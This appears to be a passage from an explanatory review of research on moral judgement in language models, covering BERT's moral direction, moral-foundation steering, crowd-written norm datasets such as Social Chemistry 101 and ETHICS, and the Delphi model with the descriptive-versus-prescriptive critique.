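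The starred entries point to a problem with the design. The word "divorce" does not occur in the 1987 news, yet "divorce my wife" ranks near the bottom there. "Travel to Germany" ranks second in the religious texts and constitutions, which never mention such a trip. Schramowski and colleagues started from an encoder that had already learned from modern web text, so some scores presumably come from that earlier training. There is also no survey from 1600 to check the older scores against. The experiment shows that the scores change with the training text, which is much weaker than the paper's claim that they trace how moral choices evolved.

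### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) involved people in the next version of the method, described in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What is Right*. They used BERT, a language model trained mainly on books and English Wikipedia, and replaced the pairs of answers with a single axis in the embeddings, which they call the moral direction.

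To find this direction, the researchers chose 54 verbs, some positive ("congratulate", "smile"), some negative ("kill", "destroy") and some neutral ("go", "become"). They put each verb into the ten questions and averaged the ten embeddings, which gave one point per verb in a space of hundreds of dimensions. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which points are most spread out. The first principal component is the direction of greatest spread. Because the questions are identical apart from the verb, the hope is that this component reflects whether the verb names something good or bad. PCA doesn't label directions as good or bad, so the researchers had to look at which verbs landed at each end before they could name the axis.

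Any new phrase can then have a score. If **u** is the embedding of the phrase and **m** is the axis, written as a vector of length 1, then:

**score = u · m**

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. With only two dimensions and an axis of (0.6, 0.8), a phrase at (−0.5, −0.5) would score −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7. The researchers divided all scores by the largest absolute value, which was that of "kill people", so that phrase scores −1.

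For comparison, they asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries to answer 117 questions of this kind with yes or no. A human score of 1 means that everyone said yes, −1 that everyone said no, and 0 that opinion was evenly split. The axis correlated strongly with both groups, at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online workers. Individual phrases show where it went wrong:

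| Phrase | Moral direction | Darmstadt students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The correlation is high largely because the list includes acts such as greeting and killing, and nearly everyone agrees on whether those are right or wrong. The axis matched neither group on eating meat, where the students were evenly split and about 90% of the online workers said yes.

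Schramowski and colleagues also tested the axis on 966 pairs of similar sentences, such as hiding during a game of hide and seek and hiding from a partner after cheating on her. It picked the more acceptable sentence 84% of the time. They then used the axis as a filter, blocking any next word that moved the sentence too far towards the negative end. When the older model GPT-2 continued toxic prompts, the filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%. This is useful, but an axis that only tracked hostile language could probably achieve much of the same reduction.

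Finding the moral axis in BERT depends on both the choice of verbs and the model's training. The axis captures 25.6% of the variation among the chosen verbs. When the researchers used random verbs instead, the first component captured 14.7% on average, and its correlation with human scores was moderate at best. The method therefore needs someone to supply verbs that already contrast good with bad. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022), a five-language study co-written by Schramowski, tried the method on plain averages of an English BERT model's word embeddings. The correlation with the online workers' scores was −0.13, compared with 0.79 for a version of BERT that had received extra training on labelled pairs of sentences. Those labels concern how two sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, so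 nobody taught the model morality, but predicting words was not enough to make the axis appear.

These early results on small models made it plausible that models learn a usable moral signal from ordinary text. Later work has looked for that signal in more detail.

### Moral foundations inside newer models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for the five moral foundations in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were the matching instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. These models process text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an activation.

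The researchers started with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation. One scenario for care describes a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. A further set described breaches of convention with no moral content. A language model wrote most of the scenarios, in the style of an existing psychological set, and people checked them. For each layer, the team then computed:

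**direction for care = average activation on the care scenarios − average activation on the convention scenarios**

They did the same for the other foundations. Subtracting the convention scenarios should remove what the two sets share, such as the sentence format and the fact that someone broke a rule.

These directions were tested on real language by projecting comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus onto them. In all seven base models, comments labelled with a foundation scored higher on its direction than comments without moral content did. The foundations are therefore present before any instruction training. Further training changed how distinct they were, and the effect depended on the developer. For instance, it made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and made all five foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

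The separation is modest, however. For the typical base model, the AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty, the weakest foundation, to 0.61 for authority, the clearest, while guessing would score 0.5. These figures are a best case because they come from the layer where each foundation stood out most. The trained classifier Mformer reached 0.83 to 0.85 on a related task. AUCs this low do not support the paper's description of the foundations as "highly separable", although a direction built from a few hundred tidy scenarios might well miss much of what a model encodes.

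The layer at which the foundations appear depends on the model. In the smallest Qwen model, the separation between moral and non-moral comments grows steadily from the early layers to the last. In some larger Qwen models, it reverses in the middle layers, so that moral comments score below non-moral ones. The
relations between foundations also differ from the theory, which groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Loyalty and authority are almost indistinguishable in all 14 models. Sanctity is separate from the rest in 12 models, and fairness is closer to authority than to care in a different set of 12.

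Yu and colleagues looked more closely using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features out of many thousands. They picked the features closest to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated these features most, and people checked the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation well, such as a care feature for graphic accounts of suffering. Others seem to represent topics in which a foundation tends to come up, such as job titles like "assistant professor" for authority and the quality of medical studies for fairness. Yu and colleagues found no feature that clearly belonged to loyalty.

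### Changing the answers from inside

A direction could separate texts without influencing what the model does. Yu and colleagues tested for an influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model processes a question. They recorded how the answers to a moral foundations questionnaire changed on its five-point scale. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, there was a layer where the answers rose or fell almost linearly with the multiple added.

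The shifts were fairly small. The reported slope implies a change of about 0.3 points at the strongest push for the instruct version of the smaller Llama model, and less than 0.1 for the base version. The push had little effect on general knowledge, lowering accuracy on a broad exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. Pushing along the ten closest features instead of the whole direction usually had a larger effect on the questionnaire, though it lowered one Llama model's exam score by about 3.4 points.

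Steering that made a model agree with every item would also produce a straight line, but a second experiment helps to exclude this explanation. The team steered the models along the difference between care and authority, gave them a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, and scored each answer relative to the model's average answer. According to moral psychology, steering towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The change went in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, although some of those cases are averages of others and so add little evidence. Four models matched every prediction, while the base version of Mistral matched none. On a single question about political views, only four of the 14 models moved in the predicted direction.

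Steering is better evidence than correlation because it shows that the directions affect the output. Steering changes how strongly a model endorses questionnaire items, which is separate from its knowledge of who holds those views.

### From association to knowledge

Sentiment could also explain all these results. Most wrong acts have unpleasant names, so an axis that measured only pleasantness would agree with people about killing and greeting. BERT's score of 0.4 for "killing time" is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since the score evidently depends on more than the word "kill". But "helping a thief" and "helping old people" both scored close to zero, far from people's answers, as if the words' pleasant and unpleasant associations had partly cancelled out. Hämmerl and colleagues likewise found that their models relied heavily on individual words and misread negation,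 so a prohibition can get the same score as the act it forbids.

Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenarios with a sentiment program. The foundations did not share a negative tone that distinguished them from the convention scenarios, so a single pleasantness axis is unlikely to explain the results. Individual foundations did differ in tone, with loyalty the most positive and authority the most negative. These are also the two foundations that the models barely distinguished in Reddit comments. This may be because the contrast between them captured the tone of the scenarios, which did not help with the comments.

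The other difficulty would remain even if an axis were purely moral. A phrase has one embedding and therefore one score on a given axis. "Gambling" cannot score low for Indonesia and near neutral for Australia. Adding the country to the phrase does not necessarily help. In the simplest case, the embedding of "gambling in Indonesia" is the sum of a part for the action and a part for the country, so that:

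**score = (action · m) + (country · m)**

The country then adds the same amount to every action's score, which can only make a society stricter or more lenient on every action. In Pew's figures, Swedes object less than Argentinians to abortion but more to marijuana, and no single amount per country can produce both differences. Real encoders combine words in more complicated ways, so their scores can depart from this sum, but the choice of 54 verbs would not make those departures match Swedes' views. Hämmerl and colleagues themselves call a single axis limiting and in some contexts inappropriate.

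Using five directions instead of one does not solve this, because they track which moral concern a text raises, not how a given public judges the act. Yu and colleagues also caution that their evidence comes from English. A model that fails on these directions may still have the knowledge. It could have learned "most Indonesians disapprove of gambling" as an ordinary fact about Indonesia, which only a probe about Indonesians would reveal.

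## Rules and judgements written by crowd workers

An axis in an embedding gives every action a score, but it contains no rule that a reader could check or dispute. From 2020 on, several research teams instead paid people to write norms down or judge written cases, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb from such workers. Each is a one-sentence norm that joins a judgement to an action, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

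### From a wedding dispute to a set of labels

The collection starts from 104,000 situations, each about a sentence long. They come from four sources:

- 32,000 titles of posts on a Reddit forum for confessions
- 30,000 titles from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong
- 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a set of short stories about everyday life
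- 12,000 titles from the advice column Dear Abby

One of the forum titles is "wanting to uninvite an (ex?)-friend from my wedding for shit-talking our marriage". The team took only the titles, so the workers did not know what the friend had said or how long ago. They wrote between one and five rules for each situation. In slightly shortened form, the rules for this one are:

1. Someone who pays for a celebration may invite whoever they want.
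2. It is reasonable to take back a wedding invitation if the guest is no longer a friend.
3. It is tacky to tell someone they can't come after inviting them.

The second and third rules conflict, and the collection keeps both. That seems right, since the conflict is presumably why the person asked.

Workers were told to explain the basics of good conduct as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense without the post and apply to other situations. For a post about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, a rule about last Tuesday is too narrow and "It's rude to be cheap" is too vague. A good rule is that shoppers don't usually have to tip cashiers in grocery stores.

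Next, a worker splits each rule into its judgement ("tacky") and its action (telling an invited guest not to come), and labels it on 12 dimensions. The table shows four of these dimensions for the third rule. The last column gives plausible answers made up for illustration, not the published labels.

| Dimension | What the worker decides | Options | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | How good or bad the rule makes the action | Five, from very bad to very good | Bad |
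| Agreement | What portion of people would probably agree | Under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90%, over 90% | 75–90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel about the action | Five, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for | Pressure against |
| Legality | How legal the action is where the worker lives | Illegal, tolerated, legal | Legal |

Other dimensions record which moral foundations the rule involves, which person in the situation it applies to, and whether that person is actually doing the action.

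Judgement and pressure are separate labels because they can differ. Wearing clothes in public is merely expected behaviour, yet people feel strong pressure to do it. Judgement and agreement are separate so that the collection can include unpopular opinions without presenting them as common ones. The worker has to report the judgement that the rule makes, even if they think it is wrong, and can then mark that few people would agree.

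The agreement label is still a guess, since nobody ran a poll, and the question does not specify which people it means. The 292,000 rules have 365,000 sets of labels, so for most rules the guess comes from a single worker.

### Training a model on the rules

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models of the time to produce a rule and its labels from a situation. If s is the situation, r the rule and b the labels, the model learns the probability

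**p(r, b | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | s, b)**

The first factor is the probability of a set of labels given the situation, and the second is the probability of a rule given the situation and those labels. The team joined the situation, labels and rule into one string, with a special symbol for each label, and trained the model to predict each part of the string from what came before it.

For the wedding post, a model might pick the labels "bad" and "pressure against", then write that it is tacky to uninvite a guest. A user can also fix the labels in advance. If the user sets the judgement to "expected or OK", the model should write something closer to the second rule.

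People then checked whether the models' rules and actions fitted their labels. Forbes and colleagues report micro-F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.91, depending on the dimension. For a label with one right answer, micro-F1 is the share of cases that are right. The next table gives the scores of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, when the labels were fixed in advance, and the scores for picking a rule from the collection at random.

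| Dimension | GPT-2 XL | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
| Something one does, or something that happens to one | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Moral foundations | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Judgement | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Whether the person is doing the action | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The model scored highest on legality, but most of the actions are evidently legal, so a random rule fits the legality label as often as the model's own does. The model improved most on judgement and pressure, where it scored about twice as high as random choice, so it had learned to approve or condemn on request. It had not learned to tell a widely held rule from a fringe one, and it did slightly worse than random choice on agreement with the rule.

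### Whose rules they are

Forbes and colleagues limit the collection to English-speaking cultures in North America. They expect judgements of punching someone to be similar across many cultures, but judgements of kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting to vary. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

Nothing in the rules indicates this limit, so training on them cannot teach a model to distinguish one American worker's opinion from a view held by most of the world. The agreement label does not help, because the workers were presumably thinking of the people around them when they chose it.

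Estimates of agreement also varied among the workers. For 400 of the rules, the team collected labels from 50 workers per rule. Women, people in cities and people with more education tended to give higher estimates of how many others would agree, although the effects were small.

### Four other collections

Other teams tested different kinds of knowledge. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of tasks based on theories from moral philosophy. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used full posts and readers' votes from the forum where the wedding dispute appeared. For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), workers wrote stories around rules from Social Chemistry 101. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collected norms that apply only under stated conditions.

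| | ETHICS | Scruples | Moral Stories | NormBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of knowledge | A short scenario with a verdict or a ranking | A personal story with a count of votes | A norm with one action that follows it and one that breaks it | A behaviour in a specific situation |
| Who wrote it | Crowd workers in the US, Canada and Britain; Reddit users for the long stories | Reddit users; crowd workers judged pairs of actions | Crowd workers | Crowd workers in the US, with roles and behaviours suggested by GPT-3 |
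| Task | Classify or rank scenarios | Predict how votes split over who is in the wrong; pick the worse of two actions | Recognise or write actions that follow or break the norm, and their consequences | Decide whether the behaviour is expected, okay or unexpected |
| Size | Over 130,000 examples | 32,766 stories with 626,714 votes; 10,000 pairs | 12,000 stories | 155,423 norms |
| Disagreement | Drops items on which workers disagree; keeps about 1,000 divisive stories apart | Keeps the full count of votes | Leaves out controversial norms | Publishes annotators' political leanings and moral foundations scores |

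(All of these except NormBank later went into the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data for the model Delphi, as did Social Chemistry 101.)

ETHICS is the only one of the four that tests several moral theories separately. In the deontology part, for instance, a model has to recognise that teachers should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner. In the utilitarianism part, it gives each scenario a number U for how pleasant it is. Training minimises

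**loss = −log σ(U(better) − U(worse))**

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the better scenario is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. One model trained this way gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a score of 14.9, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

Scruples tests whether a model can follow a long account told by one of the people involved. In one story, the narrator closed the door on a salesperson before he could introduce himself, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. On full stories, the best model had an F1 of 0.305, while people had 0.490. Picking the worse of two briefly described actions was much easier, and the best model scored 0.783 while people scored 0.804. Lourie and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is in understanding the story rather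 than in basic moral judgement.

Moral Stories gives a model a norm and tests whether the model can apply it. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour or let her run free. On norms unlike those in training, the classifier RoBERTa recognised the moral action in 84% of cases when given only the action and in 92% when also given the norm. Adding the consequences raised this to 99%, but only because of a flaw in the data. The workers had given moral actions happy endings and immoral ones unhappy endings, so the tone of the ending was enough to identify the moral action. Writing a suitable action was harder. Raters found that only 66% of one model's actions followed or broke the norm as required, and a method that combined several models raised this to 89%.

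NormBank tests how a norm changes with the situation. Workers started from a behaviour and described conditions that would make it expected, okay or unexpected. A customer may drink coffee in a café, but the barista on duty may not. Conditions can also interact. It is okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A program that checked each condition separately would find both acceptable and get this case wrong. NormBank includes the country as a possible condition, but the workers all lived in the United States.

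The model scores given here for ETHICS, Scruples and Moral Stories come from 2020. They show which tasks were harder for models of that generation, but not what current models can do.

### What a majority label hides

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted only clear-cut cases. For most tasks in ETHICS, five workers relabelled each item and the team kept it if at least four agreed. This removes fewer disputed cases than one might think. Suppose that 70% of all workers would call an action wrong and 30% would not. The probability that at least four out of five random workers call it wrong is

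**0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.53**

More than half of such actions would therefore enter the collection labelled as clearly wrong, just like kicking a dog. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese collection of about 78,000 items with the same categories, also excludes items on which evaluators were split.

A model trained on this data gets no examples of disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect with about 1,000 Reddit stories on which the votes were nearly even. A model that had learned to identify divisive stories should have been less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. The certainty of the three models tested separated the two kinds of story with an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.69.

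The filter also affects comparisons between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers in India to relabel the short commonsense items, and the majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. The team suspects that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms rather than different morals. But these items had already passed the agreement filter, and the workers who wrote them had avoided divisive topics. The high match rate is therefore weak evidence of agreement on subjects such as divorce, on which opinion varies widely between countries.

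Lourie and colleagues kept the votes instead. To score a prediction, they compare it with the whole distribution of votes:

**cross-entropy = −Σ (share of votes for an answer) × ln(predicted probability of that answer)**

Suppose 60% of voters blame the author and 40% blame the other person. A model that gives "author" a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.60 both predict the majority answer. Their cross-entropies are 1.23 and 0.67, where lower is better. The first model scores worse because it gives too little probability to the minority answer.

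They also changed what the models output. A standard classifier produces one probability per answer, and 0.5 for "author" is ambiguous because it could mean an even chance that everyone blames the author, or near certainty that half the voters do. Their version produces a positive number α for each answer. The predicted share for an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means a more confident prediction. With two answers, values of 1 and 1 predict an even split with little confidence, while values of 100 and 100 predict it with high confidence. For RoBERTa on the full stories, this change improved the cross-entropy slightly, from 1.046 to 1.030. They estimate that an ideal predictor, which knew exactly how the community divides on each story, would reach 0.742.

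A vote count still does not explain why people disagree. In NormBank, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another marked it as unexpected. The second annotator probably did not know the custom, so counting both votes equally would be a mistake. When independent evaluators checked a sample of NormBank, a majority judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview, but some of the entries may be wrong.

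### Fifty answers to each rule

The 400 rules with 50 workers each make it possible to compare models with more than one person's opinion. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, gave them to 11 models in August 2024, including GPT-4o, two Gemini models and three sizes of Llama 3.1. For each rule, the models had to estimate what portion of people would agree, using the same five options as the workers. With the options numbered from 0 to 4, the measure is

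**distance = |most common human answer − model's answer|**

If most workers chose "75–90%" and the model chose "about 50%", the distance is 1.

The wording of the prompt changed the results a lot. On rules from the confessions forum, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average distance of 1.73 with a plain question and 0.61 when a table explained the options. For the smallest Llama model, adding a description without the table raised the average distance from 0.77 to 2.56. This variation makes it hard to treat any one figure as a model's view of social norms.

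Galarnyk and colleagues then compared each model with separate groups of workers and concluded that models are closest to younger, wealthier people. The evidence on age is fairly consistent, as nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties. The evidence on income is weaker. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to those earning less than $30,000. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children, which may just reflect those people's age.

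The question also limits what these results can show, because it asks what other people think. A model whose answers are close to those of the young workers shares their estimate of public opinion, which may differ from their own moral views.

The workers hardly agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032, where 0 is the level expected by chance, so two workers' answers to the same rule differed about as much as answers to different rules. The models' alpha was higher, between 0.109 and 0.155 depending on the prompt, and Galarnyk and colleagues suggest that models may therefore leave out minority views. When workers agree this little, the most common answer may have only a small lead, and in a small group a few people could change it. The comparison between groups has the same weakness because it depends entirely on those most common answers.

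### The same verdict on different grounds

Even when a verdict is unanimous, the reasons for it can differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, chosen because they seemed to need moral judgement. Three annotators from a pool of five relabelled each item. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, did the same task.

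These three models matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items. They did best on commonsense morality (91% to 94%) and less well on justice (82% to 88%). Two annotators agreed 88% of the time, so the models had little room to score higher. Gemma 12B, a small open model from Google, reached 79% overall but only 51% on utilitarianism, where guessing between two options would give 50%. These figures can't be compared with the results from 2020, when the best model averaged 71%. The items were different, the labels were new, and some of the earlier tasks gave credit only when a model classified a whole group of related examples correctly.

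The annotators and models also had to choose reasons from a fixed list. For a wrong action, they could pick one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Overlap is the number of principles both picked divided by the number either picked. If one picks harm and promises and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For items with a single reason, the measure is how often the two agree.

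| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Two leading models | Annotator and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense morality | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a verdict on justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

One excuse concerns a driver who should pay at a toll booth but refuses because the car is stolen. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it morally wrong. Another excuse was innocent: someone who had to walk the dog answered that they had walked him yesterday. All the annotators marked this irrelevant, while several models marked it morally wrong.

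For the excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57.0% of cases. The annotators appealed to promise-keeping more than to any other principle in this part, and the models did so far less. In commonsense morality, the leading models chose respect more often than the annotators (25.7% of mentions against 18.4%).

A difference like this could matter in a new case, such as a driver who can't pay the toll because someone has stolen her wallet. A model that reacts to the mention of theft might reject her excuse, while one that considers whether the excuse bears on her duty to pay would accept it. Machidon and colleagues raise the possibility that models will generalise differently from people, but their experiment does not test it.

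The table also shows that the annotators agreed little on the principles behind deontology verdicts. Their overlap with one another was 0.265, hardly more than their overlap with the models. The systematic shift in which reasons the models preferred is clearer evidence that they differ from the annotators, but part of it could come from the answer format. For example, driving a stolen car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll, but the form allowed only one answer. Machidon and colleagues also point out that the reasons a model gives are not necessarily what produced its verdict. Their annotators share a broadly Central European background, so the study compares models with one small group of people. All three annotators, for example, thought that someone who sells a customer a nice truck deserves the customer's recommendation. The three leading models disagreed, and people elsewhere might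 too.

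## Delphi and the dispute over describing versus prescribing

In 2021 a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained a model, Delphi, on most of these crowd-written collections. Given a description of almost any action, Delphi returns a judgement such as "It's rude". The public demo received over four million queries and a good deal of criticism, much of it about whether a machine should issue moral judgements at all.

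### From 292,000 rules to 1.7 million examples

The training data is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a different collection from NormBank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built it by rewriting existing datasets as questions and answers:

| Source | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 |
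| ETHICS (short everyday scenarios only) | 20,948 |

Scruples supplied another 28,296 pairs of actions to compare, but these play little part in the published results. To teach Delphi to reject racist and sexist remarks, Jiang and colleagues included the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of online posts that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or harmless.

The 1.7 million sentences come from a much smaller number of separate human judgements. Moral Stories, for example, has 12,000 stories with two actions each. The team wrote each action in six forms: alone, with the situation, with the situation and the person's intention, and each of these three again as a question. That makes 12,000 × 2 × 6 = 144,000 pairs. For the rules in Social Chemistry 101, a program also reversed the judgement. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became "It's wrong to turn down trips you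 don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok".

Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). Some of the Delphi team had already helped to train this version on common-sense questions for an earlier project, which is useful because a judgement can depend on physical facts, such as what happens when a child touches a socket with a coin. Training on the Norm Bank then raised the probability of the crowd's judgement for each situation, usually by minimising

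**loss = −Σ log p(judgement | situation)**

where the sum covers all the training pairs. For a described action, Delphi returns a label (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase.

### What the 92.8% measures

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that Delphi agreed with people 92.8% of the time on pairs held back from training. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. The researchers conclude that general training does not give a model enough moral sense and that it needs explicit moral teaching.

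The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on about 1.4 million pairs with the same sentence templates and labelling habits as the test. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had to infer the labels' meaning from a prompt. With 30 examples, GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8%. Without examples, it labelled 52.3% of the described actions correctly, while always picking the most common label would have scored 66.1%, so it probably misunderstood the task. A smaller version of Delphi trained on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 pairs, reached 86.9% on a related measure, so much of what Delphi learned in training could be the format.

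The two headline figures also come from different measurements. Delphi's 92.8% averages two scores from raters who judged whether its written answers were plausible, while GPT-3's 60.2% averages two automatic scores for choosing the right label. Delphi did even better on the automatic scores (93.5% and 98.0%), so the difference in measurement does not explain its lead.

These figures are now out of date. In tests by Machidon and colleagues, leading general-purpose models agreed with the majority verdict on ETHICS items about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

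### Killing a bear, and other changes of context

A harder test is whether the judgement changes when the circumstances do. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a bear:

| Situation | Delphi's judgement |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |

A method that only added up pleasant and unpleasant words could not produce this pattern, because "save" and "please" are both pleasant. Delphi also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as unacceptable, while GPT-3 had classified it as good.

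Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of this kind and report that Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 when given three examples and 72.6% when given thirty. When an added detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, but it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time.

Other details changed Delphi's judgement when they should not have, sometimes because it was responding to particular words rather than to the situation. It rated practising drums as okay at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It was right about "a cute bear" but wrong about "an ugly bear". It rated genocide as wrong but acceptable "if it creates jobs", apparently because job creation usually accompanies good actions.

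Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 general-purpose models on dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do some good. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family". For each change, they computed

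**shift = P(model breaks the rule in the new version) − P(model breaks the rule in the original)**

They asked each model about each version 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the options. If a model chose to kill the leader in 12 of 60 runs (20%) for strangers and 18 of 60 (30%) for family, to use invented numbers, the shift would be 10 percentage points. Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points.

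In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's judgements shifted in the same direction as the models'. People moved most when the victims were close to them (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefit (8.3 points), which was the change that moved the models most on average. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also did not reliably predict agreement on the shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the originals and the small model OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes' shifts across the dilemmas followed people's more closely for two of the three changes. With only 20 dilemmas these correlations are rough, but they suggest that a high score on fixed cases, like Delphi's 92.8%, does not show that a model will adjust its judgements as people do.

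The experiment has no control in which the added details are morally irrelevant, so it is unclear how much of the shift comes from the reasons and how much from the extra text. A shift is also not necessarily a fault. Sauter and Schirmer point out that a legal assistant might need to ignore family ties, while a personal assistant might need to consider them.

### Bias, culture and the people behind the labels

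To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, and they counted each disagreement as an error. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

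When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Without "should", the sentence can be read as a description of current conditions, and a person can doubt that homeless people are able to exercise all their rights without being prejudiced against them. Some of the original errors may therefore be descriptive answers to a question that the researchers meant normatively.

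Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct. But it also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Delphi was very unlikely to learn this from the Norm Bank, because the judgements in it came mainly from educated, white Americans. Its knowledge of Vietnam presumably came from the text that T5 had been trained on earlier.

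The first version of the Delphi paper described its data as diverse. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that nothing in it showed that the workers differed in age or background, and that combining several datasets does not make the result diverse. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues had conceded this point, writing that Delphi represents "a limited slice of the demographic population".

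### The objection that Delphi issues norms

More varied annotators would not have satisfied the critics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the task itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. At best, Delphi reproduces the judgements of the people who supplied its data, at the time they gave them.
2. This could be useful as a description of those people's views. Researchers would then have to check it against surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments, like any other method of measuring opinion.
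3. But Delphi does not return a statement about those people. Given a case that none of them judged, it returns "It's wrong".
4. To call an act wrong is to say how people ought to behave.
5. Delphi therefore issues norms, even though its training data only records opinions.

The fourth step affects how to treat disagreement in the data. A survey can report without contradiction that 60% of people accept something and 40% reject it, but a system that treats both judgements as norms has to choose between them or contradict itself. A system trained on such data will tend to give the most common answer.

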